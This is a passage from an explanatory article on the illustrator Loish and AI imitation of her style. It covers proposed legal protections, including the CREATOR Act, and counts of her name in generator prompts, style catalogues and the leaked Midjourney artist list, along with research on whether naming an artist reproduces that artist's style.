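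Visser would forbid the second of the three pictures above as well as the third. In his view, a notice that the artist didn't make the picture doesn't help, because the user still profits from the artist's effort. He would also place the burden of proof on anyone who publishes a recognisable imitation, and they could clear themselves by disclosing the prompt. AI companies would have to refuse requests for the style of a living artist, as OpenAI had announced DALL-E 3 would.

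His second argument relies on EU data protection law. He suggests that an artist's work is personal data if people can identify her from it, and that her name in a prompt certainly is. To use either, a company would need her consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs hers. The argument seems far-fetched for style, since a museum that sorts its paintings by artist would also be processing personal data, but it is more convincing for her name.

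Visser's theory fits Loish's instincts better than copyright does, because it would restrict people who imitate her style with prompts but not students. Its weakness is that it depends so much on effort. The Supreme Court left styles free so that artists could build on each other's work, and that reason still applies when the work becomes easy. Easy imitation also doesn't always cost the artist a sale. Loish no longer takes personal commissions, so someone who generates a private portrait of their sister in Loish's style hasn't deprived her of one, though they might otherwise have bought a print.

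Dutch lawyers hadn't settled the matter by June 2025. IE-Forum's *Stellingen over stijlnabootsing met AI* (2025), a list of propositions for a legal conference, includes both Visser's view and the opposite one, that anyone may imitate a style, whatever technology they use. It also includes the questions of what a personal style is and whether it can become diluted.

### The CREATOR Act

The *CREATOR Act* (2026) would give American visual artists a new right to control "stylistic impersonation". Representatives Beth Van Duyne, a Republican, and Yvette Clarke and Valerie Foushee, both Democrats, introduced it in the House on 2 June 2026. The right would cover pictures made by deliberately using AI to emulate features that the public associates with an artist. The picture must also combine those features in a way that is likely either to mislead a reasonable viewer about its source or whether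 the artist approved it, or to affect the market for the artist's work.

A prompt containing the artist's name could prove intent. Courts could award $10,000 to $100,000 per picture against a commercial actor who did this intentionally, and up to $150,000 in wilful cases. The definition of an artist has no nationality requirement, so Loish could perhaps sue over pictures distributed in the US.

The student's study would not violate the bill, because it involves no AI. An uncredited AI picture on sale would be the clearest violation, if Loish could prove what the seller typed. The credited AI picture is harder to classify. The credit makes it less likely to mislead anyone, but an effect on her market would be enough by itself to make it a violation. Adobe's *The CREATOR Act is the protection artists need* describes the bill as limited to commercial impersonation, but the bill also covers "public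 distribution", which it defines to include posting a picture online.

Adobe has championed the bill, according to Axios' *Bipartisan members introduce new bill to protect creators from AI style theft* (2026), and would face little liability under it. A stock site wouldn't be liable for users' pictures if it removed them promptly after a valid notice and banned repeat offenders. It wouldn't have to look for violations, so artists would still have to search for them, as the Adams estate complained. The developer of a general-purpose generator would be liable only if it both configured and marketed the system to imitate a specific artist. The bill wouldn't let anyone sue over training data alone, so it wouldn't address Loish's main complaint from 2022.

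Two other provisions could hurt the artists the right is meant to help. Artists could sign the right away by contract, so a studio might require an illustrator to do so before hiring her, then generate pictures in her style without her. The right also excludes "commonly used visual styles". If enough people generate pictures that look like Loish's, a defendant could argue that her style has become common, and the number of imitations would then weaken her claim.

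The bill went to the House Judiciary Committee, and PolicyRisk lists Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, as joining the sponsors on 23 June. It had not become law by late November. Giella (2026), in *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions*, leaves it out of her survey of proposed bills and reports that courts are still applying existing copyright law to AI. If the bill doesn't pass before a new Congress begins in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

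## Where her name appears in prompt counts, style catalogues and artist lists

Loish was the third most named artist in a large collection of Stable Diffusion prompts from August 2022. Her name also appears in several style catalogues, which are public websites or files that list artists' names, usually with sample images generated using each name. It is unconfirmed whether she is on the Midjourney style list, the spreadsheet that caused an outcry in January 2024.

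### Style catalogues

Midlibrary, a catalogue for Midjourney users, has a page for "Lois van Baarle, AKA Loish". According to the site's disclaimer, its team makes the samples with Midjourney, the samples don't represent the artists' real work, and the non-profit project has no connection to the artists.

Artvy, a site with a free image generator, calls Loish "an art style created by Lois van Baarle" and invites visitors to make pictures in it. It lists the style's features as vibrant colours, expressive characters and whimsical elements, which would also describe the work of many other illustrators. This is close to what she objected to on Adobe Stock, because the page uses her name to attract people to a product, though it does credit the style to her.

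Two Midjourney users, Randolin and LiviaTheodora, tested artists' names in a shared spreadsheet. They put each name into the same short prompts, such as "character concept art by", and fixed the random seed so that only the name changed. "Lois van Baarle" is near the top of this sheet and of a later one for Midjourney's version 6. In the later sheet, they note that the subject of a prompt now overpowers the artist's style "pretty fast" and suggest giving the name two to three times as much weight as the subject. They also thank the artists and ask readers to click through to the artists' websites. This comes fairly close to Loish's rule about credit, although people who see only the generated pictures won't see the links.

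People who run Stable Diffusion on their own computers often use a free interface called the web UI, which can load a file of ready-made style prompts. *Stable Diffusion Artist Styles* (jonshipman, 2023) provides such a file with hundreds of artists' names. It has an entry for "Loish", whose prompt is "style of Loish", but none for "Lois van Baarle". Because this was one user's unofficial file, it doesn't show whether she was on any list that developers distributed with the program.

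A catalogue entry shows that somebody thought her name was worth trying. Testing whether the name affects the output requires comparing pictures made with and without it. Manav Mashruwala's *Stable Diffusion Artist Study* did this with four plain prompts, including "a beach" and "a portrait of a woman", and counted 497 of 522 artists (95%) as recognised by Stable Diffusion. But users could suggest artists for the study, and they probably suggested names they already liked to use. Recognition is also fairly weak evidence that the model can imitate an artist closely. *StableDiffusion CheatSheet*, another catalogue, warns that the generated styles imitate only certain aspects of an artist's work, such as colour or medium.

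### How often people typed her name

In *No Longer Trending on Artstation* (2024), McCormack, Llano and colleagues used language-processing software to find people's names in three collections of prompts. The first, DiffusionDB, holds prompts that people entered on public Discord channels while Stable Diffusion was in beta testing. The other two come from Midjourney's Discord channels. The percentages below are shares of the prompts that mention a person's name, not of all prompts.

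| Collection | Prompts | Users | Most named artist | Tenth artist | Lois van Baarle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDB, 2022 | 1,528,513 | 10,173 | Greg Rutkowski, 9.58% | Norman Rockwell, 0.68% | Third, 1.12% |
| Midjourney, 2022 | 145,080 | 1,681 | Craig Mullins, 4.10% | Mike Mignola, 0.80% | Not in the top ten |
| Midjourney, 2023 | 936,589 | 34,429 | Wes Anderson, 0.51% | Anne Holtrop, 0.23% | Not in the top ten |

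In DiffusionDB, only Rutkowski and the American illustrator James Jean ranked above Loish, and she was the only woman in the top ten. Her 1.12% represents fewer than about 17,000 prompts, since not every prompt in the collection named someone.

These figures count prompts rather than users, and the busiest DiffusionDB user entered 5,630 prompts, so a handful of enthusiasts could account for much of her total. The count may also be too low, because the study's table lists her only as "Lois Van Baarle", and software that looks for people's names could easily miss "loish" typed as a single lower-case word.

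Counts of Rutkowski's name vary widely with the sample and method. *What is in a Text-to-Image Prompt* (2023) found his name in 41.06% of 72,980 Stable Diffusion prompts, including slight misspellings and mentions alongside other artists. Because the counts vary so much, it is safer to say that Loish's name was one of the most popular in early Stable Diffusion prompts than that it ranked third.

The same paper suggests paying artists according to how often users type their names, much as streaming services pay musicians. At a hypothetical rate of one cent per prompt, the prompts in DiffusionDB would have earned Loish at most $171 and Rutkowski at most $1,464. The dataset covers only two weeks and about 10,000 users, so a year of payments from a large company could be much larger.

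McCormack and colleagues introduce their tally by quoting Loish's question about why visual artists were being treated differently from musicians. She asked it about four months after the DiffusionDB prompts were written, when her name was already popular with Stable Diffusion users, but the statement as quoted doesn't mention prompts.

Other counts indicate scale but include no figure for her. In September 2022, the website Lexica tracked more than 10 million Stable Diffusion images and prompts. Rutkowski's name had been used about 93,000 times, compared with roughly 2,000 or fewer each for Picasso, Michelangelo and Leonardo da Vinci, according to *This artist is dominating AI-generated art. And he’s not happy about it*. His count was high partly because an earlier generator, Disco Diffusion, had offered his name as an example prompt, and because he had added English alt text to his pictures,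 which made them easy for a model to learn from. A high count can therefore reflect people copying each other's prompts as well as admiration for an artist.

*Stylebreeder* (2024) lists the 18 artists' names used most on Artbreeder, another image-making site. They range from Tom Bagshaw, with 812,355 uses, to Guweiz, with 99,543. Loish isn't among them under either name.

The video-editing company Kapwing took artists' and illustrators' names from Midlibrary for its article *The Most-Used Prompts For AI Videos and Images* and counted the prompts on Midjourney's Discord server that contained each name. As of August 2025, the Chinese digital artist WLOP led the illustrators with 166,415 prompts, followed by Rutkowski with 134,695. Alphonse Mucha, one of Loish's influences, led the fine artists with 230,794. The article's text gives no figure for Loish, but Kapwing may have counted her name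 without reporting the result, since Midlibrary has a page for her.

Kapwing searched for 897 keywords, including cities and fast-food chains. Creative Bloq's *New figures show which artists are most ripped off using Midjourney* points out that names Kapwing didn't search for could have been used more often. The totals also don't show how often prompts name an artist. In a random sample of 10,000 Midjourney prompts, Su and colleagues found that 74.5% named no artist, 14.7% named one and the rest named two or more.

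### The Midjourney style list and the court exhibit

A Google spreadsheet titled "Midjourney Style List" was circulating online on 31 December 2023, according to It's Nice That's *Hayao Miyazaki, Matt Groening and Keith Haring among artists allegedly used* (2024). Jon Lam, a storyboard artist at Riot Games, shared it on Twitter in a post that reached 8.1 million views, Ocula reported. The spreadsheet listed more than 16,000 artists' names, according to Hyperallergic's *Database of Artists Used to Train AI Leaks to the Public*.

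The list supposedly came from Midjourney's developers, who were working on the program's ability to mimic particular artists and styles. Lam also posted screenshots in which developers appear to discuss loading names from Wikipedia and other sources. The Art Newspaper reports that in one screenshot Midjourney's chief executive, David Holz, apparently welcomes the addition of 16,000 artists. PetaPixel's *Court Docs Reveal Midjourney Wanted to Copy the Style of These Photographers* (2024) dates the messages to early 2022. Access to the spreadsheet soon became restricted, though part of it survives on the Internet Archive.

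The artists' lawyers in *Andersen v. Stability AI* submitted a shorter list of about 4,700 names as an exhibit in November 2023, a month before the spreadsheet circulated, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Viral Lists Reveal Artists Whose Work May Have Trained an A.I. Art*. The Daily Dot's *‘Are you on it?’* (2024) says the names include art styles as well as artists, so the number of artists must be somewhat smaller.

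Some coverage seems to have merged the two documents. Creative Bloq's *Leaked Midjourney artist database could be a moment of reckoning* describes a 24-page list of over 16,000 artists that is included in the lawsuit. That would be about 667 names a page. A list of 4,700 names would have about 196 a page, which is much more plausible, so the page count probably belongs to the exhibit.

Creative Bloq quoted Loish in that report but didn't say that she was on the list. Ocula and The Art Newspaper name more than a dozen people on it, including Yayoi Kusama, Frida Kahlo and Rutkowski, but not her. It is therefore unconfirmed whether either list includes her, as "Loish" or "Lois van Baarle". She is not one of the ten plaintiffs in the *First Amended Complaint* (2023), but that has no bearing on whether her name is in the exhibit.

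If the spreadsheet is genuine, a name on it means more than a name in a fan's catalogue, because it suggests that Midjourney wanted prompts with that name to work. It wouldn't prove that the company had trained on the artist's pictures. The list also includes made-up styles such as "carpetpunk", companies such as Nintendo, and a six-year-old who made a drawing for a hospital fundraiser in 2021. A model could hardly learn a style from one drawing, so at least one name was there for some other reason.

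Her absence from the list wouldn't show that Midjourney didn't train on her work, either. The plaintiffs allege that the company trained on LAION-5B. If it did, whether it used her work depends on which of her pictures were in that dataset.

### Testing whether a name produces the style

Casper, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Success of Diffusion Models at Imitating Human Artists*, tested whether generated images could be matched to the artists named in the prompts. They chose 70 living artists who published or sold their work, were active on digital art platforms and had more than 100 images in the LAION data. They asked Stable Diffusion 1.5 for "Artwork from" each artist, then used CLIP to match each image to one of 73 labels, made up of the 70 artists and three generic descriptions such as "Digital Artwork".

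CLIP chose the right artist 81.0% of the time on average over ten rounds. With 70 randomly generated names instead, it was right 8.6% of the time, and guessing would have scored 1.4%. For the 250 artists with the most images in the data, it was right 81.2% of the time.

This is good evidence that artists' names had specific effects in Stable Diffusion 1.5, but it doesn't show that the imitations were good. CLIP can match an image to an artist by subject matter, so imitations of a painter of mermaids might score well even if the brushwork looked nothing like hers. Stable Diffusion 1.5 also uses a CLIP text encoder, so the generator and the model scoring its images may have shared some associations with each name.

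In a second test, the researchers compared one real picture by each artist with ten imitations of that artist and 690 imitations of the others. For 63 of the 70 artists, the real picture was significantly closer to the imitations of that artist. When the researchers paired real pictures with artists at random, about 16 of the 70 comparisons were significant. That is well below 63 but still far more than chance would produce, probably because ten imitations of one artist resemble each other and so tend to be close to a given picture, or far from it, as a group.

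The paper doesn't list the 70 artists, so readers can't tell from it whether Loish was one of them. She seems to meet the career and platform criteria, but thousands of other artists would too.

Later researchers used better measures of style. *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models* (2024) compared its automatic measure with the judgment of 30 people on a style-matching task. Its analysis covered painters such as Titian and Monet as well as the digital artists Rutkowski and Ruan Jia. *How Many Images Does It Take?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2025) adopted that measure because general encoders such as CLIP can't reliably tell similar artists apart.

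Their paper also revises the earlier estimates of how many images imitation requires. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the threshold nearly tripled to 302 images for classical artists but rose only slightly, to 212, for modern ones. To check these estimates, the researchers trained models on varying numbers of images of new subjects and found thresholds within about 10% of them. The research did not test digital illustrators like Loish, since *How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, drew its modern artists from movements such as Expressionism and Pop Art.

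Verma and colleagues also found that, on average, only 60% of the images whose captions mentioned a person or artist showed that person's face or that artist's work. If both averages held for Loish, Stable Diffusion 1.5 would have needed about 350 captions with her name to learn her style, because 60% of 350 is 210. Counting the captions that mention either of her names, and checking the images they describe, would give better evidence of what the model learned from her than a place on any of these lists.
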